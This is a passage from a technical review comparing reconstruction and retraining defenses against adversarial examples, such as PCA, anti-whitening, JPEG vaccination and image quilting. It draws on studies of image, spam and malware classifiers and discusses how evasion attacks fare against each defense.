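Bhagoji and colleagues reported that retraining forces an attacker to use about twice the resources, but that success rates at a fixed budget were not always negligible. They suggested combining the defense with others, such as adversarial training. However, in their own tests, adversarial training had an "extremely limited effect" on linear SVMs, the classifiers for which PCA worked best.

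They also reported that a convolutional network with a clean accuracy of 98.91 percent gained little or no robustness from retraining on PCA-projected images. They suggested that its convolutional layers already encode how images are structured, so PCA had little to add. PCA might also remove some of the local detail that these layers use.

### Carlini and Wagner's re-test

Carlini and Wagner retested the defense in a study of ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. They trained 26 networks with the same fully connected design, using between 9 and 784 principal components. They ran white-box attacks, each aimed at a chosen wrong class, and measured the average l2 change the attacks needed.

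The most robust network used the first 25 components. Fooling it took nearly three times as large a change as fooling the network that kept all 784. Networks with more than 25 components had a clean accuracy of at least 97 percent, so this robustness came with little loss of accuracy.

The best PCA network was easier to fool than almost any standard convolutional network with no defense. An undefended convolutional network was also more accurate, at 99.5 percent. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the defense "is not secure against white-box attacks".

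To test whether the difference in network design explained this result, they trained a convolutional network on projected images. It reached 99 percent accuracy on clean images with at least 25 components, but it was no more robust than one trained on ordinary images. This agrees with the 2017 concession about convolutional networks.

The two groups' measurements are therefore compatible. PCA makes a fully connected network harder to attack, and the re-test found a larger improvement than the factor of two that Bhagoji and colleagues claimed. The groups disagree about the right baseline. Bhagoji and colleagues compared a classifier with and without the defense, while Carlini and Wagner pointed out that, for images of digits, the defender could do better by choosing another classifier. Their objection is weaker for data without a spatial layout, such as a list of sensor measurements, where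 a convolutional network is not an obvious alternative.

The re-test also weakened one of the original reasons to expect PCA to work, the low variance of known perturbations. Hendrycks and Gimpel had similarly reported that adversarial images put unusual weight on the later principal components, and used this to detect attacks. Carlini and Wagner reproduced the effect on MNIST but traced it to the image borders. Border pixels are almost always zero in ordinary MNIST digits, but typical attacks make some of them slightly positive. The last 74 components are concentrated on those pixels and contribute less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance.

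On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference of this kind. They also produced successful adversarial digits by changing only the first k components. Adversarial changes therefore lie in low-variance directions only for particular attacks on a particular dataset, and an attacker can avoid the directions that the defense discards.

### Coordinates and projected inputs compared

Al-Najjar and Megyeri compared the two forms of retraining with each other. In *PCA improves the adversarial robustness of neural networks* (2022), they trained fully connected networks with up to four hidden layers on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. Each network began with one of four linear steps:

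- conversion to PCA coordinates
- PCA projection, followed by conversion back to the original image space
- a random projection to fewer dimensions
- a linear layer of the same reduced size, learned together with the rest of the network.

The second option retrains the classifier on projected inputs, although Al-Najjar and Megyeri call it reconstruction. Their study therefore does not compare a retrained classifier with a frozen one.

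They attacked the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and moves the input back within the perturbation budget whenever a step exceeds it. The attacker knew about the PCA step and computed gradients through it. Each attack ran for 100 steps from each of ten random starting points, with budgets of 10 in the l1 norm (the sum of the absolute pixel changes), 1 in l2 and 0.1 in l-infinity.

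After ordinary training, the PCA networks were more robust than the others in all three norms. Their advantage over the random projection networks suggests that the choice of directions matters as well as the number. The learned layer could have arrived at the same projection as PCA, but the networks that used it were less robust. This supports the earlier argument by Bhagoji and colleagues that ordinary training does not favor robust transformations.

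In Al-Najjar and Megyeri's experiments, PCA lowered clean accuracy when the network kept few components and had no hidden layers, but this drop disappeared as they added layers. Robustness peaked at an intermediate number of components, most clearly on Fashion-MNIST. They recommend projected inputs for convolutional networks but tested only fully connected ones, so their recommendation is not evidence against Carlini and Wagner's negative result.

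### PCA with adversarially trained networks

The evidence is less favorable for networks that already have adversarial training. Al-Najjar and Megyeri trained some networks on l-infinity attacks generated during training. Adding PCA improved their robustness to l1 and l2 attacks but had little effect on their robustness to l-infinity attacks.

*Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar, 2025) found that PCA was harmful. The researchers built the projection into a network's input layer, so attacks had to pass through it, and widened the other layers to make up for the lost capacity. On both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, as the number of components fell, the adversarially trained networks lost substantial clean and robust accuracy compared with networks trained normally.

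Rao and colleagues suggest that PCA and adversarial training have conflicting aims. PCA finds a subspace that lies close to the data, while adversarial training moved the hyperplanes inside their network away from the data. But the two studies also used different settings. Rao and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 per pixel, three times the l-infinity budget in the 2022 study, and a specialized network whose internal switches depend on linear functions of the input. Neither study found that PCA improved an adversarially trained network against l-infinity attacks, though one found little change and the other found a decline.

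### Sparse components

Ordinary principal components usually give some weight to every pixel, so small changes across the whole image add up. Sparse PCA limits each component to a small subset of the pixels. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) compared small networks trained on ordinary PCA coordinates with small networks trained on sparse PCA coordinates. Both defenses are therefore forms of retraining.

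On MNIST, the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.1 per pixel lowered the ordinary PCA network's accuracy to below 80 percent, while the sparse PCA network stayed above 95 percent. Steunou and colleagues also report that sparse PCA declined more slowly under stronger white-box and black-box attacks. They also tested it on telling airplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10 photographs. If the result holds on harder tasks, ordinary PCA is not the best linear reduction for defending against adversarial examples. The result does not change the comparison with convolutional networks, which already process small groups of neighboring pixels.

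### Reconstruction on larger images

Later work on PCA with a frozen classifier had to change the method, because PCA over a whole dataset takes a lot of memory and computation when the images are large. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so the covariance matrix for a dataset of such images would have more than 22 billion entries. Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2019), in *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*, instead applied PCA to each image separately, treating its rows as the data points, which gives at most 224 components per image.

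In *PCA as a defense against some adversaries*, Gupte, Banburski and Poggio (2022) turned this into a defense for a frozen network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The defense removes an image's components one at a time, starting with the least important, and passes each reconstruction to the network until the predicted class changes. A separate detector uses when the class changed to judge whether the image is adversarial. If it is, the defense returns the new class instead of the original prediction.

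They tested the defense on 500 images with attacks computed on the undefended network. The table shows how often the class after the first change was the correct one:

| Attack | Attack setting | Correct class recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | Standard | 100% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 55.5% |
| PGD | 0.05 | 37.6% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.03 | 28.1% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.1 | 11.1% |

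The defense did best against the Carlini-Wagner attack, even though that attack is usually stronger than the fast gradient sign method. Gupte and colleagues attribute this to the attack's search for the smallest possible change. The attack raises a wrong class just above the correct one and then stops, so removing a little detail is often enough to put the correct class back on top. Choosing the network's second-ranked class, without any PCA, recovered the correct label 96.4 percent of the time.

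The perfect score therefore depends on how narrowly the attack succeeded. An attacker could set the Carlini-Wagner attack to put the wrong class further ahead, which would probably make the defense less effective. On a different network, the defense recovered the correct class only 83.4 percent of the time, even against the standard attack. Gupte and colleagues themselves suspect that an attacker who knew about the defense could bypass it.

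### PCA for detecting a single class

The PCA defense may be better suited to tasks that need less information than classification. Lo, Oza and Patel (2021), in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, note that the defense fails against white-box attacks on classifiers, but they use PCA to protect novelty detectors. A novelty detector learns to reconstruct examples of one known class and flags any input it reconstructs poorly. Because it only needs to represent one class, it can discard much more information than a classifier, which has to tell many classes apart.

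Lo and colleagues apply PCA to the detector's internal representation of an image and update the components throughout training. Combined with adversarial training, this made seven kinds of novelty detector more robust on five datasets, including against white-box attacks. Because the components and the detector adapt to each other during training, the method is closer to retraining than to adding a projection to a frozen model.

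## Why does retraining on reduced features usually give a stronger classifier, and when does it not?

Training fits a classifier's weights together, so the best value for each weight depends on the others. A reconstruction defense removes part of the input but keeps the old weights, which may no longer suit what remains. Retraining fits the weights again, this time to the reduced input. For linear classifiers, we can work out exactly what retraining guarantees, and it is less than the gap between the two defenses in the 2016 talk might suggest.

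### What retraining guarantees for a linear classifier

Let P stand for the PCA projection UₖUₖᵀ. Reconstruction turns a linear classifier with weights w into one with weights Pw and the same constant b, so the shortest distance from an input to its boundary is

|w·Px + b| / ||Pw||.

Without the defense, an input's distance from the decision boundary is |w·x + b| / ||w||. Projection cannot increase the denominator, because ||w||² = ||Pw||² + ||w − Pw||². In the spam example, the denominator falls from 14.1 to 11.3, so an email whose score stays the same is 25 percent further from the boundary. But projection usually changes the score too. The distance can shrink if the discarded directions supplied most of the score, and if the score changes sign, the classifier changes its label even without an attack.

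Retraining looks for new weights v, restricted to the subspace that PCA keeps, and a new constant c. A linear SVM chooses them to minimize

(total loss on the projected training data) + α||v||².

The loss is positive for any training point that is on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and α sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Retraining can choose the projected old weights, Pw, and the old constant, b. Because an SVM's objective has no poor local minima, retraining reaches an objective value at least as low as reconstruction does.

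Retraining can make some inputs easier to attack. In the spam example, reconstruction blocks an email when x₁ + x₂ is above 0.375, while the retrained filter blocks it when x₁ + x₂ is above zero. The two boundaries are parallel and 0.27 apart. Every spam email that both filters block is 0.27 further from the retrained boundary, but every legitimate email is 0.27 closer to it. The nearest spam and legitimate training emails are 1.15 and 1.68 from the old filter's boundary after reconstruction, and both are 1.41 from the retrained one. Retraining therefore makes it harder for a spammer to get spam through, but easier for an attacker to get someone's legitimate email blocked.

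The guarantee also covers only the training objective, which combines errors on unmodified training data with the size of the weights. Small weights tend to go with large distances, but the objective does not measure robust accuracy, and a good value on the training data may not carry over to new inputs.

For neural networks, retraining isn't even guaranteed to do as well on the training objective as keeping the frozen network. The frozen network is still one of the candidates when a network of the same design is trained on projected images, but gradient descent doesn't search all the candidates and could in principle settle on a worse one.

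### An example with three features

Refitting the weights can matter a great deal when features depend on each other. Suppose each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and three features:

- x₁ equals y 90 percent of the time and −y otherwise.
- x₂ = n, where n is +1 or −1 at random and has nothing to do with y.
- x₃ = 0.1(y − n).

The score x₂ + 10x₃ equals n + (y − n), which is y, so a classifier with these weights is always right. Training an SVM to separate the classes perfectly would give this direction. But the boundary is only 1 / √(1² + 10²), or about 0.10, from every input. An attacker can change any predicted label by shifting x₃ by slightly more than 0.1.

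The defender removes x₃, which has a variance of 0.02, compared with 1 for each of the other two features. A reconstruction defense sets x₃ to its mean, zero, and passes the result to the frozen classifier. The score is now x₂ alone, which the classifier used only to cancel the noise in x₃. Because x₂ is itself random noise, the classifier is right half the time.

Retraining on x₁ and x₂ puts all the weight on x₁, which the original classifier ignored. The new classifier is right 90 percent of the time.

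| Classifier | Weights | Clean accuracy | Distance to the boundary | Robust accuracy at an l2 budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 1, 10) | 100% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Reconstruction | (0, 1, 0) | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| Retraining | (1, 0, 0) | 90% | 1 | 90% |

Both defenses increase the distance between inputs and the decision boundary tenfold. With reconstruction, half of the inputs are that far away on the wrong side of the boundary, so the extra distance helps the defender only when the classifier already labels the input correctly.

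The result in this example depends on how the reconstruction fills in x₃. The features are correlated, and the best linear prediction of x₃ from the other two is 0.08x₁ − 0.1x₂. If the defender fills in this prediction instead of the mean, the frozen classifier's score becomes x₂ + 0.8x₁ − x₂, or 0.8x₁. It then gives the same labels as the retrained classifier, with the same distance to the decision boundary. Projection onto the top two principal components has nearly the same effect here, because the component it discards is a mixture of all three features rather than x₃ alone. Reconstruction does badly when it gives the frozen classifier inputs that don't follow the relationships between features in its training data, and a better reconstruction can do as well as retraining.

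### Why low-variance directions attract large weights

In the example, x₃ received ten times the weight of x₂ because its values were small. Bhagoji and colleagues explain this effect for principal components in general. If wᵢ is the classifier's weight on component i, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of the data along it, that component's contribution to the score typically varies by |wᵢ|σᵢ. Two components therefore have the same influence only if their weights are proportional to 1/σᵢ.

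For example, variances of 4 and 0.25 correspond to standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, so the second component needs four times the weight. But an l2 budget lets the attacker move equally far in any direction, so a step of 0.1 along the second component shifts the score four times as much as the same step along the first.

Ilyas and colleagues analyse a related case in which each class follows a normal distribution, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance. The most accurate rule gives component i the weight μᵢ/σᵢ², where σᵢ² is now the variance within each class. If the classes are equally far apart along two components with variances of 4 and 0.25, the weights differ by a factor of 16. The rule is optimal on unmodified data, so the large weights are not a training error. They prove that the vulnerability in this model comes from a mismatch between the l2 norm, which limits the attacker,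 and the distances the classifier uses. For a fixed total variance, the vulnerability is smallest when the variance is the same in every direction.

A low-variance component gets a large weight only if it also helps to tell the classes apart. Bhagoji and colleagues found that the weights of a linear SVM on MNIST generally fell as the standard deviations of the components rose. But the first component had both the highest variance and the largest weight, because it was by far the most informative.

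The best attack on a linear classifier moves the input along the weight vector, so it mostly uses the components with large weights. When the defender discards the low-variance components, the retrained classifier gives them no weight. Bhagoji and colleagues argue that the classifier loses some information but the attacker loses far more. They also expect low-variance components to be more likely than high-variance ones to reflect accidents of the training set rather than real differences between the classes.

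This is a reason to expect a gain on data such as MNIST, but it doesn't prove one. On other data, the low-variance components could carry most of the useful information.

Discarding these components may also force the attacker to make more noticeable changes. In Bhagoji and colleagues' sample images of a handwritten 7, an attack on the undefended network became visible at an l2 budget of about 1.5. An attack on a network retrained on 70 components, converted back into an image, was visible at 0.5. The attacker could only change the image along directions in which digits normally vary, and people seem to notice those changes more easily. A few sample images are weak evidence, but if the effect is general, comparing the two networks at the same budget understates the benefit of retraining.

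### Shrinking directions instead of discarding them

If large weights on low-variance components are the problem, a defender can penalize them more heavily without removing the components. The 2017 paper showed that training an SVM on data transformed by an invertible matrix B is the same as training on the original data with the penalty ½wᵀ(BᵀB)⁻¹w in place of ½wᵀw. Projection is an extreme case that leaves the penalty unchanged for the components it keeps and in effect makes it infinite for the rest.

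Bhagoji and colleagues propose a gradual version called anti-whitening. Whitening is a common preprocessing step that rescales every component to the same variance. For an SVM, this makes weights on low-variance components cheaper and so encourages the classifier to use them. Anti-whitening does the opposite by exaggerating the differences in variance. It multiplies the coordinate along component i by σᵢᶜ, where c is a positive number that the defender chooses. The penalty on that component's weight then becomes

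½wᵢ² / σᵢ²ᶜ.

If two components have variances of 4 and 0.25 and equal weights, the penalty on the low-variance component is 16 times the penalty on the other when c = 1, 256 times when c = 2, and 4,096 times when c = 3. Setting c to zero gives ordinary training.

Bhagoji and colleagues tested anti-whitening on their neural network for MNIST, using the white-box fast gradient attack. The table compares it with PCA:

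| Training data | Clean accuracy | Attack success at an l2 budget of 1.0 | Attack success at an l2 budget of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 97.47% | 41.42% | 72.42% |
| 40 principal components | 96.71% | 16.70% | 39.19% |
| Anti-whitening, c = 2 | 97.32% | 17.06% | 34.42% |

PCA and anti-whitening are about equally robust at the smaller budget, and anti-whitening is more robust at the larger one. Anti-whitening also loses only 0.15 percentage points of clean accuracy, compared with 0.76 for PCA. A likely reason is that the network can still use a low-variance component when it is useful enough. Shrinking the components too much also reduces clean accuracy, which falls to 96.83 percent with c = 3. These figures come from a one-step attack, and a stronger attack might reduce the defenses' advantage over the undefended network.

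The gain is less obvious for a neural network than for an SVM, because the first layer could learn to reverse the rescaling. Gradient descent makes this slow. Training on data transformed by B multiplies each step's change to the first layer's weights along component i by σᵢ²ᶜ, measured in the original space. The network therefore learns slowly from low-variance components, and training may end before it relies on them much.

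### Does the margin grow in fewer dimensions?

In the 2016 talk, Bhagoji and Mittal justified retraining by claiming that for SVMs, the "margin increases for lower-dimensional classifiers". This is false if the classes are separable.

Any boundary that separates the projected data, with weights v in the subspace that PCA keeps, also separates the original data with the same margin, because v·Px = v·x for every x. The full space may also contain boundaries with larger margins, so projection can shrink the largest possible margin but never increase it. The largest margin stays the same only if a best boundary in the full space already has its weights in the subspace. Projection can also make separation impossible, as in the three-feature example, where no linear classifier on x₁ and x₂ gets every label right.

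The argument doesn't apply to a soft-margin SVM, which places a band of width 1/||w|| on each side of the boundary and accepts a loss for each training point inside the band or on the wrong side of the boundary. This band can widen when the defender removes features. In the three-feature example, an SVM with a very weak penalty on large weights has a band of width 0.10 on the full data. After the defender drops x₃, the width rises to 1, and 10 percent of the training points are on the wrong side.

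Dropping a feature makes the classifier less accurate but increases the distance from inputs to its decision boundary. A strong enough penalty on large weights would have a similar effect, because the SVM would rely mostly on x₁ even with all three features available. Some of the benefit of PCA for SVMs may therefore come from regularization that the defender could have applied directly. Projection also lets the defender choose which directions to penalize, since it penalizes only the weights on discarded components.

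The improvement measured on MNIST is for a typical test digit, while the argument about separable data concerns the training digit closest to the boundary. Both can hold because the typical distance to the boundary can grow while the smallest distance shrinks.

### Robust and non-robust features in neural networks

A neural network doesn't have one weight for each direction, so the argument about variance applies to it only loosely. Ilyas and colleagues offer a more general version in terms of features. They define a feature f as any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With labels y of +1 and −1, its usefulness is the average of y·f(x). The feature is robustly useful if the average stays positive after the attacker has made the worst allowed change to each input:

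average of [the smallest value of y·f(x + δ) over all allowed changes δ] > 0.

In the three-feature example, x₁ has a usefulness of 0.8 and x₃, after scaling, has a usefulness of 0.71, so they are nearly equally good predictors. If the attacker may change any feature by 0.2, the usefulness of x₁ falls to 0.6 and that of x₃ falls to −0.71, which makes x₃ an equally strong predictor of the wrong label. Ordinary training doesn't favor x₁ for being more robust, because it rewards only usefulness on unmodified data.

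To find out whether removing non-robust features makes a network more robust, Ilyas and colleagues built a new version of the CIFAR-10 training set in four steps:

1. They trained a network adversarially, so that it relied mostly on robust features.
2. For each training image, they recorded the activations in the network's last layer before the output. These are the features from which the network chooses a class.
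3. They took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations.
4. They gave the adjusted image the label of the image from step 2.

The starting image in step 3 is unrelated to the label. Any pattern the robust network ignores therefore stays roughly as it was in the starting image, where it is useless for predicting the label. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a fresh network on the new images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in step 1.

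| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, l2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Ordinary training, features of a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, features of an ordinary network (control) | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

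At the smaller budget, changing only the training data raised robust accuracy from about 4 to 48 percent. The control network had similar clean accuracy but almost no robustness, so the gain came from the choice of features rather than the processing itself.

This is good evidence for one part of the case for retraining. Reconstruction and retraining defenses both transform the test input, so it is hard to tell how much robustness comes from the transformation and how much from the new parameters. Here the network received untransformed test images, so all the improvement came from what it had learned. A frozen network would still depend on its non-robust features, and any trace of them left after reconstruction would affect its output.

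But the experiment is not a practical defense, because the defender needs an adversarially trained network to build the dataset. That network was also far more robust than the second network, which was trained on its features. Some of the difference came from the mismatch between processed training images and ordinary test images, since the second network was more robust on test images processed the same way. A retraining defense avoids this mismatch by applying the same transformation to the training images and to every later input.

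### How much robustness can the data provide?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt this dataset and found less robustness. They used AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, to test networks trained on it. Ordinary training on the robust features of CIFAR-10 gave a robust accuracy of 18.93 percent at an l2 budget of 0.5 and 12.37 percent at an l-infinity budget of 4/255. The l2 figure is a little below the 21.85 percent in the original experiment, which used a different network. Ordinary training on this dataset therefore still gives some robustness, but much less than adversarial training does.

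*Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (2022) is more negative, reporting that several models trained on the l-infinity version of the dataset all failed against AutoAttack. Li and colleagues point out that those models were trained without data augmentation, the usual practice of adding shifted or mirrored copies of the images, and that this choice can make a large difference.

Li and colleagues also trained networks without labels, using methods such as contrastive learning, which teaches a network to match two altered copies of the same image. A network trained this way on the robust images had a robust accuracy of only 0.23 percent. They conclude that the vulnerability comes from the model as well as the data, so changing the data alone may not be enough.

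Another result from Li and colleagues is more encouraging for feature removal. They trained models on robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 in four ways and compared their accuracy with that of models trained on ordinary images. The robust images gave at least 79 percent of the ordinary accuracy, while the non-robust images gave as little as 31 percent. They describe non-robust features as shortcuts that work mainly for training with labels. If they are right, removing these features discards little information about what the images show.

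Some adversarial examples may not depend on such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this possibility. They cite adversarial examples, constructed by Preetum Nakkiran, that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing about the classes. Removing features would not prevent adversarial bugs, and retraining would replace the old network's blind spots with new ones. This would stop attacks computed on the old network, but not an attacker who could examine the new network.

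Removing non-robust features works only if the transformation separates them from the robust ones. PCA separates directions by variance, which is at best a rough substitute for robustness. A small patch of texture can have high variance and still be easy for an attacker to reverse, which may be one reason PCA helped convolutional networks so little.

### When removing features helps the attacker

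In spam and malware detection, researchers had already found that training on fewer features can make evasion easier. Unlike someone attacking an image classifier, a spammer usually can't change every feature slightly, but can change a few completely, for example by deleting or misspelling a word. So the natural limit to set on the attacker is the number of features changed.

Suppose spam always contains ten particular words and legitimate email contains none of them. If a filter gives each word equal weight and blocks any email with five or more, a spammer has to remove six words to get through. Because the words are perfectly correlated, a developer who wants a smaller model might keep only one. The new filter is just as accurate on unaltered email, but the spammer now needs to remove only one word.

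PCA would avoid this problem. The first principal component of these data gives all ten words equal weight, so the spammer would still have to remove six words to evade a filter retrained on that component alone. PCA and feature selection both reduce the data from ten numbers to one, but PCA combines the redundant features, while feature selection discards nine of them. The number of dimensions matters less than whether the classifier's decision still depends on many of the original features.

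*Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) describes two measures of this kind of security. The hardness of evasion is the smallest number of features an attacker must change in a malicious input, averaged over all such inputs. In the example, it falls from six to one. Weight evenness measures how evenly a linear classifier spreads weight across its features, from 0 when a single feature has all the weight to 1 when all the weights are equal in size.

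Zhang and colleagues then build security into the choice of features. For each candidate set, they estimate the accuracy G that the classifier would have without attacks and its hardness of evasion S, and they choose the set that maximizes

G + λS,

where λ sets how much the defender values security relative to accuracy. Ordinary feature selection corresponds to λ = 0. Their method adds or removes one feature at a time, and for each option it trains a classifier and simulates attacks on it. This takes a lot of computation, but they knew of no way to estimate security against evasion without simulated attacks. They report that the method can improve the security of spam and malware detectors that use far fewer features.

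### Substituting one feature for another

The spammer's task is easier still when one feature can replace another. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) gives the examples of replacing "money" with "cash" and "clearance" with "claerance". The message keeps its meaning, but the filter may have no weight for the new word. Earlier models of the attacker added up a penalty for every changed feature. Li and Vorobeychik instead group interchangeable words and count only the smallest penalty within each group, which makes the estimated penalty for evasion much lower.

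They tested the effect of feature selection on three datasets, including emails from the energy company Enron. They selected between 5 and 1,000 of the 3,000 Enron features, preferring those whose frequency differed most between spam and legitimate email. They trained naive Bayes, two SVMs and a neural network on each selection. A simulated spammer could send the filter a limited number of test messages to look for a small change that got through. If every such change was too large, the spammer sent the original message.

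Without an attacker, the error typically stopped falling beyond some number of features, but the best number tended to be higher when an attacker was present. Evasion could account for most of the errors when much of the email was malicious, and substitution made the effect stronger. A developer who chose the number of features by testing on ordinary email would therefore tend to keep too few. The opposite held for PCA on MNIST, where discarding most of the components made linear SVMs more robust.

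Li and Vorobeychik's simplest remedy also reduces the number of features. They merge each group of interchangeable words into one feature, such as the combined frequency of "money" and "cash", and train the classifier on the merged features. Swapping one word for another in the same group then leaves the classifier's input unchanged. They report that this made classifiers significantly harder to evade. When the features are word frequencies, merging them is a linear transformation, so training on the result is a retraining defense in the same sense as training on PCA features. The developer chooses this transformation using knowledge of what an attacker can do, whereas the PCA transformation is computed from the variance of the data.

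### Features the attacker cannot change

The most valuable features are those that an attacker must leave unchanged. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) studies these features in detectors for malicious PDF files. It defines a conserved feature as one that the attacker cannot change on its own without breaking the malware's harmful function.

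Many robust detectors rely on a simplified model in which the attacker can change any feature directly and tries to keep the total change small. One paper compared this model with attacks on working malware. Detectors designed with the simplified model had limited success when they examined a file's structure, but did well when they examined its content. In both cases, adding conserved features to the model made the detectors significantly more robust.

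Variance is a poor guide to whether a feature is conserved. For images under an l2 budget, the attacker can change every pixel, and low-variance features are often easy to reverse. But malware may need a feature that appears in only a small share of all files. That feature will have low variance, so PCA could discard most of it even though the attacker may be unable to change it. The retrained detector would then have to rely on common features that the attacker is free to change.

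## Does the comparison come out the same for compression, smoothing and generative models?

Besides PCA, researchers have used image compression, smoothing and generative models to clean images. Several groups have tested the same transformation with both a frozen classifier and one retrained on transformed images. Retraining usually worked better, as it did in the 2016 talk.

As in the talk, however, many of the attacks were computed on the original network, so they were only transfer attacks against the retrained one. Testing whether retraining made the network more robust requires an attack computed on the retrained network.

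### JPEG compression

JPEG, a common format for photographs, saves space by discarding detail that people barely notice. The encoder separates brightness from colour and stores the colour at a lower resolution. It then divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size, with larger steps for the finer patterns. A quality setting from 1 to 100 controls the step sizes.

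Suppose the step size for one pattern is 10, so a strength of 41 is stored as 40. If an attacker raises it to 43, the stored value is still 40 and the change disappears. But raising a strength of 44 to 46 changes the stored value from 40 to 50, so rounding can also magnify a change.

Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of German traffic signs. They then retrained the networks on JPEG-compressed images, a step they called "vaccinating". Each network had nine vaccinated versions, for quality settings from 100 down to 20, and each version started from the weights of the one before.

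Attacks computed on the original network also lowered the accuracy of the vaccinated versions, but less so for versions trained on more heavily compressed images. Those versions had also been through more rounds of retraining, so their parameters had probably moved further from the original network's. The smaller drops in accuracy could therefore reflect poorer transfer of the attacks rather than greater robustness.

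For the full defense, all nine versions voted on the image at nine quality settings, which gave 81 votes. The fast gradient sign method lowered the original CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 82.9 to 29.0 percent, and the ensemble raised it to 79.6 percent. On traffic signs, the attack lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 41.0 percent, and the ensemble raised it to 73.4 percent. These figures compare an undefended network with a defense that combines compression, retraining and voting, so they don't show what retraining contributed.

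Das and colleagues also attacked each vaccinated version in turn. Each attack had little effect on most of the other versions, so the ensemble's vote would probably still have been correct. But an attacker who knew about the ensemble could have targeted all its members together.

A year later, the same group tested a larger system on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. *SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) combined the votes of four vaccinated networks and compressed each 8 × 8 block at a randomly chosen quality. It compared this system with ordinary JPEG compression in front of the original network, a 50-layer ResNet. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly.

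| Defense | No attack | Carlini-Wagner | Iterative fast gradient sign | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 10.3 | 7.5 | 18.4 |
| JPEG at quality 90, frozen network | 74.8 | 74.4 | 55.2 | 45.1 |
| JPEG at quality 20, frozen network | 67.7 | 67.3 | 62.4 | 55.8 |
| SHIELD, vaccinated networks | 72.1 | 71.9 | 65.6 | 59.3 |

Light compression with the frozen network did better than SHIELD against the Carlini-Wagner attack. A small change was enough to undo that attack, as in the test of PCA on single images. SHIELD was about 3 points ahead of the best JPEG setting against the two attacks with larger perturbations. In a separate test, Das and colleagues found that vaccination alone added more than 7 points against strong perturbations.

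All of these attacks came from the original network, so the vaccinated networks faced only transfer attacks. Another test in the same study serves as a rough control. Das and colleagues compressed the attacked images and gave them to an unvaccinated 101-layer ResNet, which classified 64.2 percent correctly under the fast gradient sign method and 70.1 percent under the iterative version. Compression with the original network reached at most 55.8 and 62.5 percent.

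The deeper network was only 1.4 points more accurate on clean images. If the attacks were equally strong in both tests, switching to another network gained about 8 points without any training on compressed images. Vaccination gained about as much, so poor transfer of the attacks could account for all of its benefit.

### Smoothing and quilting

*Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) came closer to separating robustness from transfer. It tested five transformations on ImageNet, including JPEG compression, and the two that worked best are harder to compute gradients through.

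Total variation minimization is a form of smoothing. The defense picks about half the pixels at random and looks for a simple image that agrees with them, by minimizing

(distance from the chosen pixels) + λ × (total variation).

Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is low for smooth images. The parameter λ sets how much smoothing to apply. Small, scattered perturbations increase the total variation, so smoothing tends to remove them.

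Image quilting rebuilds an image from patches of other images. Guo and colleagues collected a million 5 × 5 pixel patches from clean training images. The defense replaces each part of the input with one of the most similar patches and hides the seams. The result contains only pixels from clean images, but the attacker can still influence which patches the defense picks.

They tested these transformations in three ways, with a 50-layer ResNet that classified 76 percent of clean images correctly:

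- They attacked the original network, transformed the attacked images and gave them to the same network. With either smoothing or quilting, it classified 30 to 40 percent correctly.
- They gave the same attacked images to networks retrained on transformed images. Accuracy rose sharply for every transformation.
- They computed new attacks on the retrained networks, for an attacker who has the new parameters but does not know about the transformation.

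For quilting, the table compares the two tests of the retrained network. The l2 norm of the perturbations averaged 6 percent of the image's norm.

| Attack | Attack computed on the original network | Attack computed on the retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 69.7% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 65.5% | 39.6% |
| Iterative fast gradient sign method | 65.6% | 33.2% |
| DeepFool | 65.2% | 34.5% |
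| Carlini-Wagner | 64.1% | 30.5% |

When the attacker used the retrained network's own parameters, accuracy under attack fell by 26 to 34 points, to between 31 and 40 percent. This is nearly the same range as for the frozen network when the attacker used that network's parameters. Total variation minimization did slightly better after retraining, at 31 to 48 percent. The comparison is approximate because the frozen network's ranges cover several perturbation sizes. Still, most of the large gain from retraining in the second test seems to have come from attacks transferring poorly to the retrained network.

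Retraining did improve accuracy on clean images. Quilting leaves visible artifacts, and Guo and colleagues report that it severely lowered the frozen network's accuracy even without an attack. After retraining, the network classified about 70 percent of quilted clean images correctly.

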